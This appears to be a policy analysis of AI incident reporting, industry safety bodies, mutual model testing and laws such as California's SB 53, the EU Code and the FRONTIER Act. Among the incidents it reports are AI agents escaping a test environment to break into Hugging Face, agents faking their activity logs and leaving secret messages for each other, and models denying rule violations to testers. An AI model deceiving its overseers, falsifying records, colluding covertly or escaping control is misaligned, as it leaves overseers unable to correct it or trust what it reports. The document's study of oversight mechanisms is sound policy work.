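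SAFE would offer confidentiality but no safe harbour, which is a legal promise not to use information disclosed in good faith against whoever disclosed it. An industry group can't grant one, because it has no power to stop a regulator or a customer from suing. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Cybersecurity companies have long exchanged warnings about attackers, but those warnings usually describe what a criminal did. A lawyer would be much more nervous about sending a SAFE report, because it would often describe what the company's own agent did to somebody else.

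Accascina's main objection is that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial interest in aviation accidents, to hold the reports. Whoever runs SAFE will decide what counts as an incident and which lessons are shared outside it. He wants public-interest institutions to help make those decisions from the start, without access to the confidential reports.

Replying to Accascina on CircleID, a reader named Justin Philip Flores raised what may be a deeper problem. Air traffic controllers can see a plane stray off course whether or not the pilot reports it, so a pilot who stays quiet risks being caught. Nobody has a comparable way to monitor AI agents. Accascina called this a good point but said a common system of record would be better than none.

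### Testing a rival's model

In mutual testing, competitors look for failures in each other's models, so finding those failures doesn't depend on a company volunteering its own. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025 and published their findings that August. Each ran its in-house safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They ran the tests through APIs, and each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so the tests would measure the models' own behavior.

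The tests found faults in both companies' models. Mint reports that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. OpenAI also gave the models factual questions that can lead models to make things up. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of these questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong.

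These results don't show which company's models were safer overall. A developer designs its tests around the failures it already worries about and knows how to phrase questions for its own models, so a rival's model may do worse because the format is unfamiliar. But the differences between companies' tests are also a reason for them to test each other's models, since a company's own tests are least likely to find problems its staff haven't thought of.

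In September 2026 the two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercially available models, according to Mint, citing The Information. Each would have API access to the other's models and would promise not to keep data from the tests. They had not yet signed the agreement when the report appeared.

The ban on keeping data sensibly aims to stop a developer from using a safety test as an excuse to collect thousands of answers from a competitor's model and train its own model on them. But a tester that deletes the transcripts can't easily prove its finding if the other company disputes it, or compare the next version of the model with the last. One solution would be to leave the full records with the company whose model is being tested and let an external evaluator read them when the two companies disagree.

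Limiting the tests to commercial models is a larger restriction. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a competitor with an ordinary API connection would not have seen it. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) notes Elon Musk's proposal that laboratories test each other's models before release. This would give a developer time to fix what its rival found, but it would also give the rival weeks of advance notice about a product, which is probably why the reported agreement doesn't include pre-release testing.

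A company testing its main competitor's model has a reason to search hard, because it would like to find an embarrassing flaw. But it knows that the competitor is testing its models at the same time, so both may prefer to go easy on each other. In the 2025 exercise, both companies published unflattering results about each other, which is somewhat reassuring. A promise to publish would matter more in a permanent arrangement, because each company would have longer to learn what the other will tolerate.

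### A standards body without a government behind it

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on something broader, an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing people familiar with the plan, reported that the companies had provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

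According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of that reporting, the body would support outside tests of models before release, set rules for how developers report incidents, and accredit independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out safety promises they have already made. This could be useful because in many of those promises a company only "aims to" do something. The planners had not decided whether the body should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some planners doubted it had the resources to do enough.

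The companies modelled their planned body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. FINRA's power comes from the law. Most brokers who deal with the public have to join, FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the AI body would have no government oversight and that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. Without legal backing, its harshest penalty might be expulsion, and an expelled developer could keep selling its models.

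The companies fell back on an industry-run body after a plan for one backed by the US government failed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the government-backed body in July 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The White House drafted an executive order to create it, but the order didn't win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

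Some people in the industry fear that three market leaders will write standards that smaller competitors can't afford to meet. When Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said such requests could look like "moat digging", or keeping competitors out. 李 also relays a more basic complaint from a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new institution to look as if they are responding to public worry.

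That complaint is hard to dismiss, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Forum, which also works on industry standards. The new body would add something if it accredited auditors whom developers can't choose or fire, or if it published the names of companies that broke its rules. If it only wrote more guidance, it would have little reason to exist alongside the Forum.

### A centre that outsiders could use

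People who find flaws in AI models often don't work for any of the companies in these groups. A university researcher who discovers a jailbreak that works on five models may have to contact five companies, each with its own form and publication rules. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they differed widely in which reports they accepted, what information they required and whether reporters could stay anonymous. The tool it presents, FLARE-AI, starts with three questions, then shows people only the fields that apply to their case. It then produces a machine-readable report and sends it to the right organisations.

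Even with a tool for delivering reports, someone has to decide which are urgent and follow up with companies that ignore them. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends a central organisation to do this work. It also offers legal wording that developers could adopt to protect researchers who test their models in good faith. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a shared repository with a much broader scope than the reporting duty the Forum favours. It would accept reports of confirmed harm and of situations likely to cause it, including dangerous capabilities.

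Many industries already have similar bodies for computer security. Banks, for example, exchange warnings about attacks through an information sharing and analysis centre, whose staff collect reports, remove the names and send the useful parts to every member. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for such a centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security.

Specialists seem to support the general idea. For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society helped rank possible projects. They put information and incident sharing second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Sharing came sixth for cost-effectiveness, perhaps because a trusted institution takes years to build and a small group of experts can't easily estimate what it would prevent.

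A government-led centre could give companies intelligence they lack about foreign hackers. But companies might tell it less, just as they hesitate to talk to a regulator. Keeping the centre separate from any regulator might help, since pilots trust NASA's incident-reporting system partly because a different agency enforces the rules.

### Outsiders, silent members and the public

Both groups leave out important companies. The Forum restricts sharing to its six members, although it plans to try voluntary sharing with other frontier developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined SAFE when it published the draft, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had escaped their tests and attacked other companies that summer. Microsoft and Amazon take part in both groups, but the Forum's restriction probably prevents them from sharing what they learn there with SAFE.

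According to 李, the standards body would not initially assess Meta or many developers of open-weight models, but might later if their models became capable enough. Meta belongs to the Forum, yet Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products. So a company may welcome warnings from its competitors but still refuse to let them set its safety standards.

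Admitting every developer would create a different problem, because trust is harder to build in a large group. Six companies that meet regularly can get to know each other's safety teams, and if a jailbreak leaks, there are few suspects. A group of 120 will notice more failures, but each member has less reason to trust the others with its worst ones. The group might sensibly share the raw details among only a few members and send the resulting advice to all developers, including those who would never qualify for membership.

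A member that shares nothing still hears every warning from the others and avoids the embarrassment of giving its own. The Forum's agreement is voluntary, and the Forum hasn't announced any penalty for silence. SAFE's members would promise to report, but the Linux Foundation says the scheme is designed for learning rather than blame or enforcement. In a small group, the others might eventually notice that one company never contributes and start to tell it less. But they can't be sure the company is withholding anything, because it may have had no incidents to report, or it may not monitor its agents and so not know what they did.

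It would help if a senior executive signed a statement every quarter either listing the company's incidents or declaring that there were none. A company that hid an incident would then have to lie in writing, which is riskier than simply not reporting it. SAFE's requirement to preserve evidence would let an auditor check the statement against a few weeks of records picked at random. An industry body could adopt both measures without waiting for a law, but its members would have to agree to let the auditor see their records.

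The public learns least from these arrangements. The Forum publishes general descriptions, and SAFE's members could withhold the details of a 30-day report. The 2025 tests remain the best example of openness, because readers could see what each company had found in the other's models. Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential but publishing the lessons, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that someone outside the company can review. NASA works similarly, and its bulletins are available to every pilot.

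People harmed by an incident need more than for other developers to learn from it. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Australian government described OpenAI's disclosure as inadequate after one of the company's agents got into a government health website. A confidential warning to other developers would not have helped the Australians who ran that site.

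The Forum recommends that governments not attach new reporting duties to joining a sharing group, because companies would then tell each other less. It is probably right about that, but unless the law separately requires a report, five competitors could know about a serious incident without the government of the country where it happened knowing about it.

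## The case for legal reporting duties and required outside checks

Unlike an industry body, a government can order a company to report an incident and fine it for failing to do so. People who favour legal duties argue that companies have too many reasons not to report, that companies control what a voluntary inquiry may examine, and that other developers learn from an incident only if someone is required to share the lessons.

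### What voluntary disclosure left out

A developer that announces an incident faces questions that its competitors can avoid by staying quiet. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point this out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If every developer had a legal duty to report incidents, staying quiet about one would be illegal, so disclosure would put a company at less of a disadvantage.

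Silence about AI incidents is already a problem. In May 2026, AI agents hijacked a German website, but the public didn't learn of OpenAI's connection until Reuters reported it in September, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, observes that people learned of the year's incidents from researchers, government testers, the AI companies and the companies they had breached. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws by then, but the public didn't learn of the incidents through them.

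OpenAI voluntarily let the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face break-in. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI confined them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the damage. A regulator would probably have started with those questions. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI said the report did a good job but hardly discussed OpenAI's "organizational failures".

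### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the model for the American laws. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, with extra duties for those whose annual revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeds $500 million. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report can be very short. It must include the date, a plain description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved a model in use inside the company.

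New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words, according to Arnold and Llerena. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), explains that New York's law is much like California's but gives developers less time to report and requires more detailed safety frameworks.

The European Union's AI Act covers models trained with a tenth as much computing power. Its Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed at least the safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

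| | American state laws | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | California: in force. New York: takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois: already law by July 2026 | Signatories expected to comply since August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 |
| Who must report | California: developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. New York: similar | Developers of models trained with at least 10^25 calculations and offered in the EU, unless the AI Office exempts them |
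| What triggers a report | The same four kinds of critical safety incident in all three states, three of which require actual harm | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York: 72 hours | Two days for infrastructure, five for cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
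| Who receives it | California: the Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety agency in the 24-hour cases | The European AI Office |
| Who else may see it | California: the governor, legislature, federal government and relevant state agencies. The public gets an anonymised annual summary from 2027 | EU confidentiality rules apply, but the Commission and member states can share information with other countries under agreements |
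| Outside check | California: none required, though large developers must describe how they use third parties | External evaluators must test each new frontier model unless it counts as similarly safe or safer. No outside investigation of incidents |

The European reports contain far more. A company with an unresolved incident must send an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The report must cover the root cause, the chain of events and any repairs, and the company must keep its records for at least five years. The Code's introductory text, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, says record-keeping has to begin before anything goes wrong because the relevant information is often scattered and may have been overwritten by the time a company notices an incident. The same text states that a report is not an admission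 of wrongdoing, which should make lawyers slightly less reluctant to file one.

The definitions affect whether and when a developer must report a theft. If the bribed administrator at Halyard, the invented cloud provider, had copied the weights of Tarn's model, Tarn would have five days to report the theft under the Code. Under SB 53, it would have to report the theft only if it led to a death or an injury, and by then the thief might have been running the model for months.

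### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell outside California's law

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
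- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The provisions on weights and loss of control didn't apply because nobody was hurt, even though agents that leave their test environment and attack another company have escaped control in the ordinary sense.

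SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk partly fits the Hugging Face incident. The model conduct it covers includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which OpenAI's agents did carry out. But the risk must also be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm at Hugging Face was far below that scale.

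Only the deception provision remains, and whether it applies is less certain than Snow's statement suggests. In July, Arnold and Llerena weren't sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nothing public showed that they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR provided some of that evidence in late August, when it reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs and left secret messages for each other. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, since OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not whether the agents would deceive their developer.

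The hardest condition to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk. One could argue that hundreds of agents attacking a real company together show such an increase. Arnold and Llerena thought the link between this break-in and a disaster of the scale the law describes was too remote, and noted that most improvements in a model's abilities increase risk somewhat. Both readings are defensible, but officials reached theirs more than two weeks before the best public evidence of deception appeared.

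This points to a flaw in the law's design. A company has to determine whether its model meant to deceive it, and what that implies about the risk of a future catastrophe, before it knows whether it must send the state a short report. An investigation should answer those questions, and one purpose of a report is to tell the authorities that they may need to start one.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments narrowed the provisions on weights and loss of control by adding the words about death or bodily injury. Without those words, the Hugging Face break-in might well have counted as a loss of control. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for an ordinary data breach, but much harder to accept when the company's own models carried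 out the attack.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches requires no death or injury, so it fits the break-in better than anything in SB 53. The notification doesn't prove that OpenAI had to report, because a cautious company might report an event just below the threshold. Still, European officials heard about the incident through an official channel, while the incident never triggered California's deadline.

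### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its brief on 18 September 2026. It found fault with both the American and the European rules and made seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and use inside the company.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
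4. Require more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage companies to report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

The first two would change which incidents count as reportable. A model under test may be more capable than any model on sale and have fewer safeguards, as in the Hugging Face case. SB 53 covers such models in principle, but because it requires injury or deception, most of what they do can go unreported. If Hugging Face had blocked OpenAI's agents before they got in, the incident would have been a near miss, and other developers could have learned almost as much from it.

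The recommendation on attribution matters because a victim can't ask a developer to stop an attack until it knows whose agents are responsible, and a regulator can't enforce a deadline against an unknown company. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and five days passed before OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own.

If agents can alter their own logs, investigators need a preserved copy that the agents can't reach. The EU's rule on keeping documents for five years is of little use if the documents are wrong.

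The last recommendation addresses a gap that remains even under the European rules. If OpenAI sent the AI Office an excellent report, no rule would ensure that its lessons routinely reached Anthropic or Google. California's anonymised annual summaries will come too slowly, and will probably be too vague, to help an engineer fix a flaw.

### The Frontier Model Forum's objections

In May 2026, four months before GovAI's brief, the Frontier Model Forum raised concerns about broad triggers, early deadlines and the effect on voluntary sharing. These concerns apply to several of the brief's recommendations.

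The Forum warns that trivial reports could bury serious ones, and that companies will interpret a vague definition differently, making the results impossible to compare. It wants definitions tied to concrete thresholds or kinds of harm, written with help from the companies that must report.

Breadth and vagueness are separate problems, however. SB 53 is narrow but still vague, because lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether an event shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". A rule requiring developers to report whenever their agents enter another organisation's systems without permission would cover more events and be much easier to apply.

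The concern that regulators would receive too many reports is more serious for near misses. Few developers would have to report, since the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter expected it to cover only about five to 15 companies. But each may run a great many agents, and a developer with good monitoring might record thousands of attempts to get past a barrier. Arnold and Llerena suggest that less urgent material could go into periodic reports, and that companies could combine and anonymise some of it. Regulators might then receive a separate report for each real breach and a quarterly count of blocked attempts, and could ask for details if one company's count suddenly tripled.

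Other researchers also favour a mix of compulsory and voluntary reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to examine how compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends both kinds of reporting, plus a channel for reports from the public and an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. The Forum also accepts compulsory reports of serious events, so the remaining dispute is over which near misses, if any, must be reported.

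Current laws don't demand a root cause within three days, though the Forum's complaint about rushed explanations would be a good argument against a law that did. California lets a company amend its report when it learns more, and the EU gives companies until 60 days after an incident ends to file the final version. Arnold and Llerena would ask only for a simple notice if a fuller report would distract engineers from stopping the damage. A developer that knows its agents are inside someone else's computers can report that in one sentence, even while it is still dealing with the incident.

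The hardest objection to answer is that reporting duties could discourage voluntary sharing. A well-drafted law can reduce this risk by tying the duty to the incident itself, not to membership of a sharing group. A company would then owe the same report whether or not it had told its competitors, so keeping quiet within the Forum would not exempt it.

Candid reports could still lead to lawsuits. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed safe harbours for this reason in 2024, and GovAI now proposes piloting them. Deciding how much liability to remove is hard. If a company could escape all liability by reporting quickly, Hugging Face might have no claim against OpenAI for the cost of the break-in. A narrower safe harbour would stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence but leave victims free to prove their case in other ways. It is unknown whether that would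 be enough to make companies candid, which is a reason to try it on a small scale first.

A company that has to report what it finds may also look less hard for problems, a danger the Forum's brief doesn't discuss. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, companies have a reason to do it badly or skip it. A reporting law therefore works best when monitoring is also required and someone outside the company can tell whether it happened.

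### Who checks that companies report

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident, makes a misleading statement about its compliance or breaks its own published framework. This makes voluntary promises partly binding, because a company must now follow the safety rules it wrote for itself. But $1 million is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and an earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

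SB 53 also provides no routine way for the state to find out about a violation. Its whistleblower protections help, because employees with safety responsibilities can go to the attorney general without losing their jobs. Members of the public can send in reports too, but they rarely know what happens inside a laboratory. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

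In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required leading AI companies to undergo a third-party audit every year. Newsom vetoed it after eight members of Congress called its concerns "hypothetical" and OpenAI's leaders opposed it. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, left the audits out of the later bill. He now believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. He is not neutral, but OpenAI itself has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

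Unlike auditors, the EU's external evaluators test what a model can do, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access before release. An evaluator might discover that a model is good at breaking out of test environments without learning that it had already broken out of one in June. To find that out, someone would need the company's permission to read its logs and interview its staff.

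Some of this work may need a public investigator with legal powers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on AI legislation, points out that American aviation has both confidential reports and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and can demand evidence. In 2022 the United States created a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board produced a respected investigation of a break-in at Microsoft, but it could not demand documents and had no law to protect it. The government dissolved it in January 2025, halfway through an inquiry into the hacking of telephone companies.

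The quality of an outside check depends on the people who carry it out. The experts who led work on the EU's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and worried that nobody there had time to follow where the technology was going. A regulator with too few specialists might file away a report about deceptive agents without realising that it was important.

### The FRONTIER Act and other bills in Congress

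The United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI at the start of December 2026. The most developed proposal on incident reporting is the FRONTIER Act. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI said its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

It would require a report within 72 hours. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, three of its four triggers involve no harm: unauthorised access to a developer's weights, a model that deceives the developer to defeat its controls, and a loss of control. The essay, which was not written by a lawyer, interprets loss of control as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in even if the agents had got no further than the open internet.

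The duties grow with the size of the company. Every developer above 10^26 calculations would report incidents. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an annual independent audit. Developers that reach $5 billion and $10 billion on the same measures, about five companies, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously. That organisation would have to alert the government within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend a model, even one used only inside the company, for an initial 45 days.

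The essay also finds serious gaps in the bill. It gives officials no power to demand documents, provides no money for the office that would receive the reports, and doesn't protect whistleblowers, although it would let members of the public submit reports. Any law of this kind also carries a subtler risk. A developer under pressure to reduce the number of escapes might train its model not to escape, or might accidentally train it to escape only when nobody is watching. The number of reports would fall in both cases.

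State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and help enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). But the original bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in incident reporting, audits and risk transparency, and would have displaced the laws in California, New York and Illinois. If a court later struck down the federal duties, the ban on state rules might survive, leaving neither federal nor state duties in these areas.

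Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that on 19 November Trahan released a revised outline under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. The revised outline is a large improvement for people who want strict rules, but someone will have to decide what "more protective" means. A 72-hour deadline clearly protects the public better than a 15-day one, though it is harder to rank a state rule that requires short reports of every near miss against a federal rule that requires long reports of a few.

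The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the new majority as eager to investigate AI companies but not yet agreed on AI policy. At a debate on 1 December, a technology lobbyist, a privacy advocate and a Utah legislator all wanted more oversight of AI but disagreed about whether federal rules should replace state rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

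A second House bill, from the Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals only with reporting. Developers would have seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about events such as stolen weights or a model that resists shutdown, and could add details later, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours. As Moran describes it, the bill includes no audits, so it would rely on companies to recognise and report incidents themselves.

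### What Anthropic proposed

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in became public, Anthropic (2026) published *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal for federal legislation. The company wrote that "self-assessment is not enough", though its own safety policy depends heavily on self-assessment.

Its proposal would require large developers to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator, which would have no financial interest in the developer, would read the full risk report, use the most capable models, question staff about the safeguards and publish its own opinion. It would have to keep real secrets, but the developer couldn't otherwise stop it from publishing criticism. The government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, to prevent companies from choosing a lenient one.

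Anthropic was more cautious on incidents. It would make developers report stolen weights even if nobody was hurt, which fills a gap in SB 53. But developers would still have to report a loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury, and Anthropic copied California's wording on deception and its 15-day deadline. Lawyers could therefore have had the same argument under Anthropic's definition about whether OpenAI needed to report the Hugging Face break-in.

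Anthropic would accept a federal law that overrides state rules only if it was at least as strong as the toughest measures in the proposal, and it wants fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the proposal, because a large developer can afford an evaluator more easily than a small one. But the proposal covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending, so it is hard to see it as a way to crush small competitors.

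### Promises at the White House and a pilot abroad

The Trump administration has been wary of reporting laws, at least at the state level. In February 2026 it told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that included a 15-day incident reporting requirement. The bill had cleared a committee with no votes against it but then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

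September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on promises instead. Its pledge of outside checks goes further than SB 53, but no court can enforce it. If a company wrote the pledge into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine it for breaking the pledge. This would still be a weak guarantee, because a developer can revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

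National laws also don't ensure that reports reach other countries. California can send reports to the federal government, and the EU can make confidentiality agreements with other governments, but a country outside such arrangements may not learn of a failure in a model its hospitals use. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small incident-reporting pilot to address this. He was speaking at an online AI safety meeting that Finland and Norway hosted for 22 countries and the European Commission, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

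Interested countries would first agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. Wong wants to include near misses that existing laws don't cover. He points out that governments and businesses run into failures when they use AI models, but most safety information still comes from the developers. A hospital could report that an agent had tried to open patient files without permission, and the report could reach other countries even if the developer had never noticed the attempt.

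The pilot is only a suggestion so far, and it wouldn't require anyone to report anything. The shared categories might be its most useful early result. The same break-in fell below the threshold in California but led to a notice in Europe, and officials in different places can't compare their records until they agree on what to count.

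## Can a corporate group's own rules govern transfers between its companies?

Companies in the same corporate group can pass each other sensitive material without any outsider noticing. Tarn, the invented developer, sent its model to its Japanese subsidiary without the virus test result that explained the filter. No industry body or regulator was involved, and a law on incident reporting would not have applied because nothing had gone wrong yet. A group could write its own rules for such transfers. The closest existing example is in EU privacy law, which lets groups write binding rules for sending personal data between their companies.

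### How binding corporate rules work

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts sending personal data (information about an identifiable person) outside the EU, because a company could otherwise avoid the law by moving its files abroad. *Unlocking the Potential of Binding Corporate Rules (BCRs) in Health Data Transfers* (Corrales Compagnucci, Fenwick and Haapio, 2024) describes the main lawful routes. If the European Commission has decided that a country protects personal data well enough, companies can send data there freely. If it hasn't, the sender and recipient can sign standard clauses that the Commission has approved in advance, or a corporate group can adopt binding corporate rules, a single set of internal rules for all the companies concerned.

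Suppose that Tarn has an Irish subsidiary that serves European customers and an office in India that handles their complaints. Article 47 of the GDPR, which GDPR.eu's *Art. 47 GDPR Binding corporate rules* reproduces in full, sets out what Tarn's rules would have to contain. Among other things, Tarn would have to:

- list the companies in the group, the kinds of data they send, the countries they send it to and the purposes;
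- keep to those purposes, collect no more data than it needs and limit how long it stores the data;
- set conditions for passing the data to anyone whom the rules don't bind;
- train the staff who regularly handle the data;
- appoint someone to monitor compliance, and set up audits and a complaints procedure.

The rules must bind every company concerned and its employees, so agreement by head office alone is not enough. Groups usually bind the companies through a contract between them, and the employees through their terms of employment.

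The rules must also give rights to the people whose data the group sends. If the Indian office leaked a French customer's messages, she could complain to a data protection authority or go to court in the EU, and claim compensation. The Irish subsidiary would be liable for the leak unless it proved that the Indian office wasn't responsible, so she wouldn't have to sue a company in India or work out which of Tarn's offices had made the mistake.

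Before relying on the rules, Tarn would need to submit them for approval to a data protection authority in one EU country, and authorities in other countries where it operates might join the assessment, as the European Commission's *What are binding corporate rules?* explains. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, then gives an opinion on the draft decision. The first authority approves the rules once they are in line with that opinion. The EDPB's *Binding Corporate Rules* lists opinions from 2026 on the rules of the gambling company Flutter and the engineering company Fluor, so the system is in regular use.

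Once its rules were approved, Tarn would have to report any changes to the authority. It would send its audit results to the parent company's board and to the person who monitors compliance, and the authority could ask to see the results. Tarn would also have to warn the authority about any foreign law likely to undermine the rules, such as one that forced the Indian office to give customers' messages to the police.

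Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues note that approval of a group's rules usually takes a long time, and that the authority doesn't check whether each use of the data is lawful. The company sending the data remains responsible for that, and may need to add protections for some destinations.

### What the regulator adds

Binding corporate rules support part of the case for self-regulation. The group writes the rules, so it can fit them to its own offices and computer systems. Article 47 also doesn't require an outside firm to carry out the audits.

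A regulator approves these rules and can read the audits, and a customer can take the group to court, so the rules aren't evidence that unchecked self-regulation works. None of these checks applies to the safety policies that AI developers, such as Anthropic, write for themselves.

It is also unclear how well binding corporate rules protect people. Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues report that companies with approved rules see business benefits, and that customers treat the approval as an informal certificate. These benefits help explain why groups put up with a slow process, but they aren't evidence that groups with approved rules leak less data.

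A data protection authority compares a group's rules with a detailed law that already protects personal data. Copying this system for transfers of model weights would require a similar standard for what counts as safe, and an authority whose staff could tell whether a group met it.

The system also has a narrow reach. Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues found it of limited use in genetics, where most sharing takes place between separate organisations. AI developers likewise send much of their sensitive material to cloud providers and evaluators outside their group. But Article 47 allows common rules for a "group of enterprises engaged in a joint economic activity", so companies without a common owner might use them if they worked together closely enough. Rivals that only occasionally shared warnings probably wouldn't qualify.

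### Where privacy law already applies

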